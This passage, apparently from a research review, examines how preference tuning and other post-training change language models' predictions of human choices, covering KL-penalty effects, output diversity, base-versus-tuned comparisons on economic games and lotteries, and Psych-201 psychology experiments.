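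The direction of the KL penalty affects how well the tuned model predicts people. RLHF penalises the tuned model's KL divergence from the reference model, which is averaged over the tuned model's own answers, so answers it has stopped giving hardly count. Negative log-likelihood is averaged over people's answers, so it rises sharply when the model almost never gives an answer that people often give. In the gamble example, if the other option has a reward advantage of 10β, the tuned model almost never picks the gamble. Its KL divergence is only 0.92, but its negative log-likelihood is 5.8, compared with 0.67 before tuning.

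*ARMOR* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in reasoning training. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence that training penalises, but the divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly, because the model still dropped some of the reference model's alternatives.

Real training may also stop well before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping early itself acts as a penalty, but that the exact formula probably doesn't hold then. The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

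### Which stage narrows the output

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured four small models before tuning, after supervised tuning, and after preference tuning. For preference tuning, they applied DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF) separately to each supervised model. The table gives the perplexity of each model's own text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

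| | Untuned | Supervised tuning | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

Supervised tuning accounts for over four-fifths of the total drop in Pythia-1.4B with either method, but well under half in Pythia-2.8B. Supervised tuning trains the model to copy example answers and uses no reward, so preference collapse and the KL penalty can't explain its part of the narrowing.

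These are old, small models, and Li and colleagues measured them on continuations of toxic prompts, using settings that already reduced randomness. Lower perplexity there doesn't show that the models would also predict less variety in people's choices.

In newer open models, the training data affect output variety as much as the training stage does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through post-training. Variety fell steeply during supervised tuning when the supervised examples came from just two teacher models, but fell most sharply at DPO when they came from a broader mix of sources. Preventing the models from writing out their reasoning lowered their accuracy but did not restore the variety, so the narrowing was in the weights and not only in the answer format.

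On some tasks, nearly all the variety Olmo 3 lost consisted of wrong answers. Losing them improves an assistant, but a model that predicts people has to keep the wrong answers that people give. On other tasks, the correct answers became more alike.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a much weaker effect in Tülu 3. Answers to 200 questions were sampled and grouped by meaning. Supervised tuning reduced the average number of groups by 0.45, to 9.02, but the average rose to 9.31 after DPO and reasoning training, which was not significantly different from the base model's average. All of Tülu 3's answers fell into one group for only 0.5% of questions, compared with 4.0% for Zephyr, another DPO-tuned model, and 28.5% for Qwen3-14B.

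Preference tuning therefore narrows some models' output more than others', and sometimes it is not the main cause of the narrowing. How much a given loss of variety harms predictions also depends on how much people disagree on the question.

### From an assistant's answers to its forecasts

The formula applies separately to each prompt. A rater who marks down a reply for recommending the 1% chance of $400 is judging advice. "What share of people would take this gamble?" is a different prompt, with its own possible answers and rewards.

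If questions like that appeared in training, the effect would depend on what raters believe about other people. Preference tuning would reduce the bias if raters knew that 60% take the gamble and rewarded accurate forecasts, but raters who thought hardly anyone takes it would reward forecasts that are too low.

If such questions never appeared, the formula gives no prediction for them. Any change in the forecasts would depend on how the model generalises from giving advice to predicting behaviour. The effects of tuning might well carry over, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer. Preference tuning on advice could then explain why GPT-4o's own choices were so similar to its predictions of other people's, but so could a tendency, learned before preference tuning, to calculate expected value whenever a gamble appears.

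Only an experiment can separate these explanations. Researchers could ask a model what it would choose and what it predicts other people would choose, before and after preference tuning. In the worked example, the model's own choice of the gamble falls from 60% to 36%. The further its forecast for other people falls from 60% towards 36%, the more of the tilt has carried over. Gambles like this one would also distinguish a tilt towards rationality, which should lower the forecast, from sharpening, which should raise it.

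## 120 matched pairs on games and lotteries

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well base and tuned versions of the same models predicted thousands of choices that people made in games. Their 120 matched pairs come from 23 model families and range from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. The base models nearly always predicted people better in games with several rounds, while the tuned models usually predicted them better in one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

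This is good evidence that post-training changes how well a model predicts people, but weaker evidence that it makes models overestimate rationality. The study measured closeness to a rational benchmark only in the one-shot games, where the tuned models were the better predictors.

### The games

The main comparison covers 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game. Three of the games come from *GLEE*, a collection that Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) built to study language models in economic games. They also had 3,405 people play against language models through a website.

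- **Bargaining** (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and the money loses value with each round of delay.
- **Persuasion** (3,180 decisions): over 20 rounds, a seller tries to talk a buyer into buying products that may be good or worthless. The person plays the buyer.
- **Negotiation** (1,182 decisions): a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price. The person can accept, reject, or leave and trade with an outsider for no gain.
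- **Repeated matrix games** (3,900 decisions): two players choose between two options at the same time, for ten rounds.

The matrix games are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had tested GPT models on both. In a later experiment by the same group, 195 people played both games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know when the game ends, the rational strategy is to defect in every round. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one, and people often solve this by taking turns.

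The other games have rational benchmarks too. In a single round of persuasion, the buyer should ignore what the seller says, because the seller profits from every sale. If the product is good with probability p, and a good product is worth v times its price, the buyer gains (pv − 1) times the price on average by buying. With p = 0.5, the buyer should always buy if v is 3 and never buy if v is 1.2. Over 20 rounds, the buyer can also learn from the seller's record, which makes the benchmark much harder to calculate.

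### One bargaining decision

Suppose Bob is dividing $10,000 with Alice. Each round of delay cuts the value of the money by 10% for both of them, and neither knows when the game will end. Alice first offers Bob $3,000, and he rejects it. He proposes an even split, and she rejects that. Now she offers him $4,500.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved this game in 1982 for players who are fully rational and can keep bargaining indefinitely. If a dollar received next round is worth δ_A to Alice and δ_B to Bob in today's money, then whenever Alice makes an offer she should keep this share:

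(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B) = 0.1 / 0.19 = 52.6%

That leaves Bob 47.4%, or $4,737. He should accept nothing less, because he can reject the offer and claim 52.6% in the next round, which is $5,263, worth $4,737 today. A rational Bob would therefore reject $4,500.

The answer would be the same if $4,500 had been Alice's opening offer, because nothing that happened earlier affects what Bob can get from now on. A real person might accept because Alice has raised her offer, or refuse because her first offer was insulting.

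Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules, Bob's role, the dialogue so far and the start of an answer that stopped just before the decision. They then read the probabilities of the possible next tokens, without having the model write a chain of thought. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54, "reject" 0.36 and all other tokens 0.10, the predicted acceptance probability is 0.54 divided by the two decisions' total of 0.90, or 60%.

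The researchers record a 1 next to the prediction of 0.60 if Bob accepts the offer and a 0 if he rejects it. A model's score is the correlation between its predictions and these outcomes. Even a model that predicted every probability exactly would score well below 1, because individual choices are partly unpredictable. For example, if half of all offers had a 30% chance of acceptance and the other half had a 70% chance, that model would score 0.40.

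The prompt puts the model in Bob's place, so a tuned model might give its own choice instead of predicting his. To check, Shapira and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the models to predict what a participant had decided. With this wording, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation, compared with 101 to 5 with the standard wording. Confusion about whose choice to give is therefore unlikely to explain the tuned models' poor scores.

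### How often the base models won

Shapira and colleagues counted a comparison only if it passed two filters. Both models had to give the decision tokens at least 80% of their probability on average, which removed models that were not really answering the question. At least one model also had to reach a correlation of 0.3 with people's choices, because when neither model can predict those choices, which one scores higher is mostly luck.

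| | Base wins | Tuned wins | Base wins, no filters | Tuned wins, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 | 87 | 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 | 94 | 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 | 99 | 21 |
| Total | 213 | 22 | 380 | 100 |

The filters removed 245 of the 480 possible comparisons, including 94 of the 120 in negotiation. They enlarged the base models' lead, which is 9.7 to 1 with the filters and still 3.8 to 1 without them.

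Prompt format also accounts for part of the base models' lead, but most of it comes from the models themselves. The main comparison used each tuned model's usual chat template and plain text for the base models. With plain text for both, base models won by 5.0 to 1. With the chat template for both, base models won by 5.3 to 1, although the researchers say they had never trained on it.

Shapira and colleagues calculate that a result as lopsided as 213 to 22 would have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ if base and tuned models were equally good. This understates the probability because the calculation assumes the comparisons are independent. All the pairs were tested on the same human decisions, 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, and some pairs share a model. Still, the result is consistent across developers, with base models winning most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, including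 17 to 0 for Llama and 16 to 3 for OLMo.

A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.7. The published correlations for four of the pairs show how much the margins vary:

| | Bargaining: base | Tuned | Matrix games: base | Tuned | Lotteries: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | −0.22 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
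| Yi-34B | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

For models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median base model led its tuned version by 0.36 in bargaining but by only 0.11 in the matrix games. Both gaps were smaller for models under 3 billion parameters, at 0.22 and 0.04, so the base models' advantage does not appear to be specific to small models.

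The negative correlations mean that the tuned Llama-3-8B tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people rejected. Sharpening alone is unlikely to cause this, because it pushes each prediction away from 50% but keeps the offers in the same order, from least to most likely to be accepted. Post-training probably changed how Llama ranked the offers.

Shapira and colleagues also present their results as the first behavioural evidence of preference collapse. But correlation doesn't measure how spread out the predictions are, so it can't show whether tuned models underestimate how often people make minority choices. Testing that would require comparing predicted and actual shares directly.

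### Where the tuned models won

In the opening round of a game, before there was any history to take into account, tuned models did better:

| | Base wins | Tuned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, round one | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Persuasion, round one | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Negotiation, round one | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
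| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Of the three round-one leads, only the one in bargaining is statistically significant (p = 0.002, compared with 0.21 for persuasion and 0.28 for negotiation). In all three games, the base models' large advantage appears only after round one.

Some of that change could come from which games are still running. Bargaining and negotiation end when someone accepts an offer, so the later rounds contain only games in which the players rejected the earlier offers. But persuasion always lasts 20 rounds, and the lead also switched there.

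The one-shot games come from *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset contains 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games, with randomly generated payoffs between 1 and 50 points. Each person played 20 different games, each against a new human opponent, and learned the results only at the end, so nobody could build a reputation or retaliate.

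Tuned models won 57 to 14 on these games and led in all 12 types that Shapira and colleagues distinguished. However, the correlations they publish for individual pairs do not fit this result. They all lie between −0.13 and 0.16, so no pair would have passed the 0.3 filter, yet the win counts imply that 71 did. The table may contain an error, or the win counts may come from a different calculation. Until someone explains the mismatch, the round-one bargaining result is safer evidence that tuned models do better without a history.

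### What "normative" means

Shapira and colleagues attribute the whole pattern to what they call a normative bias. Preference tuning shifts a model towards answers that raters approve of, so the model predicts the behaviour people endorse instead of how they actually behave. This helps it predict people better when they mostly behave as they think they should, but worse in long games, where they bluff, bear grudges and retaliate.

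The researchers use "normative" to mean cooperative, fair and socially appropriate when they describe what raters reward, but close to a Nash equilibrium when they analyse the one-shot games. These meanings conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the cooperative choice is never the equilibrium choice.

Tuned models can err toward cooperation. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of experiments comparing people with language models, lists a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. These were the model's own choices, but if it expected others to cooperate as often, it would overestimate how cooperative people are and underestimate how often they make the rational choice.

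In the bargaining example, a tuned model with rational-agent bias would predict that nearly everyone in Bob's position refuses $4,500, while one that expects people to be agreeable would predict that nearly everyone accepts it. Both could correlate poorly with what people did, so a low correlation would not show which error the model had made. Shapira and colleagues did not compare the models with a rational benchmark in any of the multi-round games, so the 213 wins are evidence that tuned models predict people less well, but not that they expect people to be more rational.

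### How close the predictions were to equilibrium

For the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues did calculate a benchmark. They found the equilibrium probability of each choice in every game and measured how closely predictions and people followed it:

| | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Base models (average) | 0.28 |
| Tuned models (average) | 0.41 |
| People's choices | 0.62 |

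The tuned model's predictions were closer to equilibrium than its base version's in 59 of 76 pairs, the most direct evidence in the study that post-training moves predictions towards a rational benchmark. But people followed the equilibrium more closely than either the base or the tuned models predicted. On this measure, tuning brought predictions nearer to how people behave, and neither set of models overestimated people's rationality.

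That does not rule out overestimation by the tuned models, because random errors also lower a correlation. Suppose a model's predictions would correlate with the equilibrium at 0.9 without noise. If noise made up about 80% of their variance, the correlation would fall to 0.41. A model could therefore exaggerate people's rationality and still appear to follow the equilibrium less closely than people do.

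A tuned model could beat its base version on correlation by following the Nash equilibrium more closely, yet overestimate how many people play it. In Zhu and colleagues' data, people's choices rose and fell with the equilibrium but were much less extreme. Using the equilibrium to predict those choices gave a squared error of 0.163, compared with 0.088 for predicting 50% in every game.

Results from Zhu and colleagues also weaken the claim that people behave normatively in one-shot games. They scored each theory by how much of the gap it closed between random guessing and a neural network trained on the choices. Nash equilibrium closed 24% of the gap, compared with 82% for a theory in which people are risk averse, expect their opponent to choose at random, and respond to that expectation with some errors.

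The benchmark is also odd in about a third of the games. These have more than one equilibrium in which both players choose with certainty. To get a single prediction for these games, Shapira and colleagues used the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other is indifferent between the options.

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hare always pays 10. Stag pays 19 if both choose it and 1 otherwise. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, stag pays 19q + (1 − q) on average. This equals 10 when q is 0.5, which is the mixed equilibrium. If the payoff for a joint stag hunt rises from 19 to 46, the equilibrium probability of choosing stag falls from 50% to 20%, although most players would presumably find stag more tempting. In games like this, a model that departs from the mixed equilibrium has not necessarily underestimated anyone's rationality.

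People tend to overestimate how rational others are when choosing between gambles, but Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to underestimate how rational their opponents are in games. A model that had learned both beliefs from human writing would make the same two errors.

### Lotteries without numbers

On lotteries, tuned models beat their base versions by 62 to 28. This seems to contradict the choices13k finding that GPT-4o overestimated how often people choose the higher-value gamble.

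The tasks are very different, however. The lotteries come from *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), which used a dataset of 1,000 choices, each made by about 31 people. A language model had turned every lottery into a verbal description that avoided specific payoffs and probabilities.

In one example, option A pays 1 for certain, and option B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. With the numbers visible, option B is better because even its worst outcome beats option A. But participants read only that option A may appeal for its consistency and can't offer surprisingly high rewards, while option B suits risk-takers who want the excitement of a larger gain. Choosing option A is reasonable given that description.

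Marantz and Plonsky conclude that almost any choice could count as rational in this format. A model has no expected values to calculate, so it can't show the bias that Liu and colleagues measured. It has to predict how attractive each description sounds to people, and post-training may well improve those predictions.

Shapira and colleagues say they gave the models verbal descriptions of the lotteries, although their paper illustrates them with dollar amounts and percentages. Even if the models had seen numbers, they would have had to answer without a chain of thought, and the choices13k bias appeared only when models used one.

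The two findings also come from different comparisons, since the choices13k experiment compared tuned models with people and the lottery experiment compared tuned models with base models. A tuned model can overestimate people's rationality and still predict their choices better than its base version does, especially if the base version can barely do the task.

The individual scores suggest that how well a model understood the descriptions affected its results. Tuning raised Llama-3-8B's correlation with people from 0.24 to 0.73. But in all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model did better. Qwen2-72B, for example, fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after tuning. If tuning mainly helps models that would otherwise misread the descriptions, it should help the strongest base models least. Some base models may also have already seen assistant-style data, which would reduce the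 benefit of tuning too.

This is hard to reconcile with the normative explanation. If the descriptions don't settle what the rational choice is, people can't be following it closely, so that can't be why tuned models do better. Shapira and colleagues themselves say that tuning helps with lotteries because understanding the decision and following instructions improve performance on the task. That may be correct, but it is a different explanation from normative bias.

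### Damage to some abilities but not others

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't simply make models worse at everything except being assistants, because tuned models won the comparisons on one-shot games and lotteries. That result is evidence against general damage, but it doesn't rule out damage to particular abilities. Post-training might help a model understand a short question while making it worse at picking up patterns from a long transcript.

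If a transcript shows someone rejecting three offers in a row, a base model may predict a fourth rejection by continuing the pattern, without needing to understand grudges or reputation. A tuned model may instead predict each response from the merits of the offer, as if it were giving advice. Its predictions would then be good in round one but poor in later rounds.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit this account and the normative explanation equally well. Tuned models led by 20 to 12 in the first three rounds, although that lead could be chance, and base models led by 93 to 23 in the next four. This pattern fits the normative explanation because grudges and reputations also take several rounds to develop. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models gain from modelling the opponent, from using the history or from something else.

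Researchers could tell the accounts apart by giving models the same offer after different histories, or by comparing both models with a simple rule that each person repeats their last choice. If the rule predicts people's choices nearly as well as the base models do, the base models' advantage may be mostly pattern-matching.

Like other comparisons of matched pairs, the study can't show which stage of tuning is responsible. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the test on intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which are both in the sample. A few of the pairs are also not strict before-and-after comparisons. For example, the study pairs three CodeLlama base models specialised in Python with CodeLlama's general instruction-tuned models.

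### People playing against language models

Everyone in the multi-round games played against a language model or moves that GPT-4 had generated in advance. Players of the GLEE games were not told this and saw their opponent under a name such as Alice. Players of the matrix games knew only that they might face a person or an artificial agent.

Merely suspecting that an opponent is a language model could change how people play. Teo's review includes a 2025 experiment in which people playing a number-guessing game chose lower numbers, closer to the equilibrium, against language models than against other people. The opponent's behaviour matters too. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again once its opponent had defected, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round. If GPT-4 played the same way in the human experiment, a person who defected once would have faced defection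 for the rest of the game. Their later choices might then be unusually easy to predict from the transcript, which would help a model good at continuing patterns.

The one-shot games are the only ones in the study in which people played against other people, and tuned models did better on those. Base and tuned models faced the same transcripts, so the difference in opponents doesn't make the comparison unfair, but base models may not have the same advantage in repeated games between people. The advantage shifts to tuned models when the type of opponent changes and there is no history of earlier rounds. Either could explain the shift, although the round-one results suggest that the missing history is the more likely cause.

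No one appears to have published a replication of the 120-pair comparison. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also examines open models in repeated play, but it tests whether they reproduce human patterns, not what tuning changes. Teo's theory, which overlaps with the normative explanation, is that language models retrieve the textbook solutions of well-known games from their training text, while people must work out an answer with limited time and attention.

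On that theory, the tendency towards textbook answers would begin in pretraining, since base models are trained on the same textbooks, and tuning could only strengthen it. Errors would also be largest in famous games with familiar payoffs. Zhu and colleagues generated games with random payoffs, so a model can't simply recall each solution, although it may recognise the type of game.

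## Psych-201: tuned models across hundreds of psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues compared base and tuned models on hundreds of psychology experiments, including tests of memory, language, moral judgment and logical reasoning. The tuned models were slightly worse at predicting people's behavior in every domain, so the harm from post-training is not limited to strategic games. But the comparison did not test whether the tuned models' errors leaned towards the rational answer.

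### What the models read and predict

Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, or about 125 per person. Researchers contributed the data after a public call on social media. Each participant's record is a text transcript of a whole session, with the instructions, what the participant saw, and every response.

In one experiment, participants see compound words and press E if the word exists in English or R if it doesn't. The transcript that Binz and colleagues print shows five words, and the participant makes one mistake by rejecting "seaplane". A model predicts each key press from the text before it, and its score depends only on the probability it gave to the key that the participant pressed. The table adds two invented models, which both know which words exist:

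| Word | Correct key | Key pressed | Cautious model's probability for that key | Confident model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| descentmajor | R | R | 80% | 98% |
| bunkpunk | R | R | 80% | 98% |
| seaplane | E | R | 20% | 2% |
| bloodshed | E | E | 80% | 98% |
| westscheme | R | R | 80% | 98% |
| Average negative log-likelihood | | | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Guessing would score 0.69, so a single human mistake gives the confident model a worse score than guessing. Real scores are often higher than these because many experiments have more than two possible responses, and some ask for free text. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557.

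The models, including those trained to reason, made each prediction without first writing a chain of thought, so the results show how post-training changed direct predictions. In the choices13k experiment, rational-agent bias appeared only when models reasoned in writing, so Psych-201 could miss a bias that appears in normal use of the same models.

### How large the losses are

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They report the harm from tuning as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

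d = (tuned model's average − base model's average) / standard deviation

They calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. A positive d means the tuned model predicted people less well. The last column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model is worse than a randomly chosen score from the base model, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

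| Tuned models | Average d | Chance that the tuned score is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.11 | 53% |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 54% |
| Vision | 0.07 | 52% |

These effects are small. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. For comparison, training a model directly on participants' choices, as with Centaur, improved predictions of new experiments by 0.28.

The base model still did better in almost every direct comparison. d can be small even when the tuned model is consistently worse, because people differ in how predictable they are. Suppose a base model scores 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 on three participants, and its tuned version scores 0.02 worse on each. The standard deviation across participants is 0.20, so d is only 0.10.

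Most models released as "instruct" versions have also had preference tuning, so the 0.11 is not the effect of instruction tuning alone. The loss in vision models is surprising if the cause is a push towards rational answers, because learning to process images has no obvious connection with rationality. However, vision models have often had assistant training too.

The gap also grew from one generation of Qwen to the next:

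| Generation | Average d for instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Binz and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods move models further from human behaviour. This is plausible, but the base models also improved with each generation, so a wider gap between base and tuned models doesn't necessarily mean that newer tuned models predict people worse than older ones. The pretraining data and the tuning recipe also both changed with each generation, so we can't tell from the trend which change mattered.

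The improvement in base models is evidence against the simpler explanation that more capable models expect people to be as capable as they are. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) also found that larger base models predicted people better. A tenfold increase in the size of Qwen3 improved negative log-likelihood by 0.062 on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, and by 0.118 on a set of 18 newer experiments. Greater capability therefore doesn't necessarily make direct predictions worse, although it might worsen predictions made after a model writes out its reasoning.

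### Whether tuned models are only more certain

Tuned models might correctly predict what people usually do but be too confident in those predictions. In the word experiment, raising the cautious model's probabilities to the power of 2.8 and renormalising them produces the confident model. This sharpening alone worsens the negative log-likelihood from 0.50 to 0.80 but leaves accuracy at 80%.

Binz and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on the experiments with discrete choices. The tuned models were less accurate than their base versions in every family and after every kind of post-training. Sharpening the predictions would not by itself have changed accuracy, so tuning must also have changed which response the models rated most likely.

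This rules out sharpening as the only cause, but sharpening could still account for much of the worse negative log-likelihood. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for three matched pairs on several tasks. The table shows a number game, in which people judge which numbers fit a hidden rule, and the World Values Survey. In both, the models predicted a person's next answer from their earlier ones.

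| | Accuracy: base | Tuned | Negative log-likelihood: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game: Gemma-3-12B | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| Number game: Qwen3-14B | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Number game: Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Values survey: Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Values survey: Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Values survey: Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

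On the number game, Gemma's negative log-likelihood more than doubled after tuning, although its accuracy rose slightly. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 3 to 16 percentage points, so the higher negative log-likelihood probably came mostly from overconfidence. On the survey, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than 2 points after tuning, but its negative log-likelihood nearly tripled. After tuning, Llama was much less overconfident than the other two models, so how much tuning sharpens predictions depends on the model as well as the task.

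Researchers could measure the role of sharpening in Psych-201 by reversing it. They would raise each tuned model's probabilities to the power that best fits people's responses, do the same for the base model, and compare the two. Any remaining gap would come from something other than excess certainty. No one appears to have published this calculation.

### Whether the new errors are rational

A fall in accuracy does not show what the tuned models predicted instead. Wrongly predicting that the participant will accept "seaplane" is an error toward the correct answer, while wrongly predicting that the participant will reject "bloodshed" is an error away from the correct answer, but both lower accuracy by the same amount.

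The supplement to the Psych-201 paper has no direct evidence on whether tuning makes models overestimate human rationality. It compares models with and without their chat template, reports the accuracy test, and lists the experiments. To explain the reasoning experiments, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may have learned human heuristics and biases from text, which reasoning training then overwrites by rewarding correct answers. They present this as a natural interpretation and do not test it.

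The differences between domains give the idea mixed support. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news article about the study, lists average losses that do not appear in the paper's main text:

| Domain | Average d |
|---|---|
| Psycholinguistics | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 |
| Economic games | 0.06 |

Rational-agent bias would produce a relatively large loss on reasoning problems, because they often have a valid answer. But the largest loss was in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and many experiments in that field have no normative benchmark. For example, Psych-201 includes tasks in which people write the first word that another word brings to mind or judge how similar two words are. Without a benchmark, a model can't overestimate how rational people's answers are. Binz and colleagues suggest instead that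 base models do well on these tasks because they are models of human language, and that post-training moves them away from modeling it.

Economic games had the smallest loss even though many of them have a clear equilibrium. If tuning harmed predictions mainly by making models expect rational play, these games would probably show a larger loss. However, the average could hide opposing effects, because the category includes both one-shot and repeated games, and Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models predicted people better in one-shot games but worse in repeated ones.

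Binz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which newer, more heavily tuned models showed weaker human-like biases and behaved more rationally. Differences in pretraining could also explain this change. One of the cited studies, by Shapira and colleagues, avoids that problem by using matched pairs, but in its one-shot games the tuned models still followed the equilibrium less closely than people did. The title of another, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), refers to "amplified cognitive biases" in moral decisions, so more tuning may not always produce more rational answers.

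Researchers could use Psych-201 to test this directly by looking only at questions that have a correct answer and that most participants get wrong. If tuned models give the correct answer more probability than base models do on those questions, they have moved away from how people answer. The restriction matters because on questions that most people get right, sharpening alone would make the correct answer more likely.

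### A rival explanation: continuing a person's pattern

The base models' lead in repeated games may come from continuing the pattern of a person's earlier responses, and the same could be true across Psych-201. This is an inference from several sets of results, and Binz and colleagues neither propose nor test it. With about 125 responses per participant, the models could use earlier responses for nearly every prediction. Post-training could make the models use this history less without making them expect people to be rational.

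A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two models both start out expecting a participant to wrongly reject 10% of real words. Each combines that expectation with what the participant has done so far:

predicted error rate = (n × 10% + errors so far) / (n + real words so far)

The number n measures the weight of the model's initial expectation. If n is 50, the expectation counts as much as 50 observed words. Suppose the participant rejects four of the first five real words, perhaps because they have confused the keys.

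| | Before the first word | After four errors in five words |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible model (n = 2) | 10% | 60% |
| Stubborn model (n = 50) | 10% | 16% |

The flexible model now predicts another error, while the stubborn model still predicts a correct answer. If the participant makes another error, the stubborn model scores worse on both accuracy and negative log-likelihood, although its initial prediction was just as good. This kind of gap appears only after the participant has a history, like the base models' advantage in the games that Shapira and colleagues tested.

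The stubborn model also appears to overestimate the participant's ability, because its initial predictions favour the correct answer. If it had initially predicted that nearly everyone would make mistakes, the same failure to update on the participant's history would make it underestimate a careful participant. Poor use of history and rational-agent bias are therefore different faults, though they can occur together.

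#### How much the history contains

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) trained models to predict the choices of simulated players who repeatedly picked among four options with changing rewards. A Llama model trained with the rewards scored a negative log-likelihood of 0.392, and one trained on past choices alone scored 0.475, compared with 1.386 for guessing. The model trained on past choices alone therefore achieved 92% of the other model's improvement over guessing. It also beat simple rules, such as one based on how often players repeat their last choice.

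Responses in real experiments are harder to predict from choices alone. Oh and Gobet trained base models on Psych-101 and then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments. In one experiment, the participant learns a rule for sorting shapes into categories R and C. They press R for a small white triangle, R for a big white square and C for a big black square. After each press, they learn that the correct answer was R. The model must then predict the participant's response to a big black triangle.

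With only the earlier choices, the model would see R, R, C. It could not tell that the last choice was a mistake or that the next shape was another big black one. Oh and Gobet measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived each cut:

retention = (guessing score − score with the cut) / (guessing score − score with the full transcript)

| Information left in the transcript | Average retention |
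|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and sentence format, but no details of shapes or feedback | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

A negative value means the model did worse than guessing. Models that predict people well must therefore be using what the participant saw and what happened after each choice, not just repeated key presses.

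This limits the pattern-continuation explanation but does not refute it. The stripped transcripts hide useful patterns that depend on the details, such as a participant rejecting every low offer. Oh and Gobet also trained their models on full transcripts and then tested them on an unfamiliar format, which may have made the history look less useful than it is. They did not test the effect of removing only the earlier choices, and they did not compare base models with assistants.

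#### Whether tuning weakens the use of history

Sorensen and colleagues come closer to testing the explanation by measuring how well models adjust their predictions to examples in the prompt. Many tasks give the model one person's earlier answers, while others use samples from a random process. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7.

To check whether tuning had made models worse at using examples of any kind, they ran the same test on eight ordinary tasks with correct answers. Tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so the harm was mostly limited to tasks where the model had to learn something new about a person or process. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one possible cause, that tuning gives models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, like the stubborn model's, but they leave testing this to future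 work.

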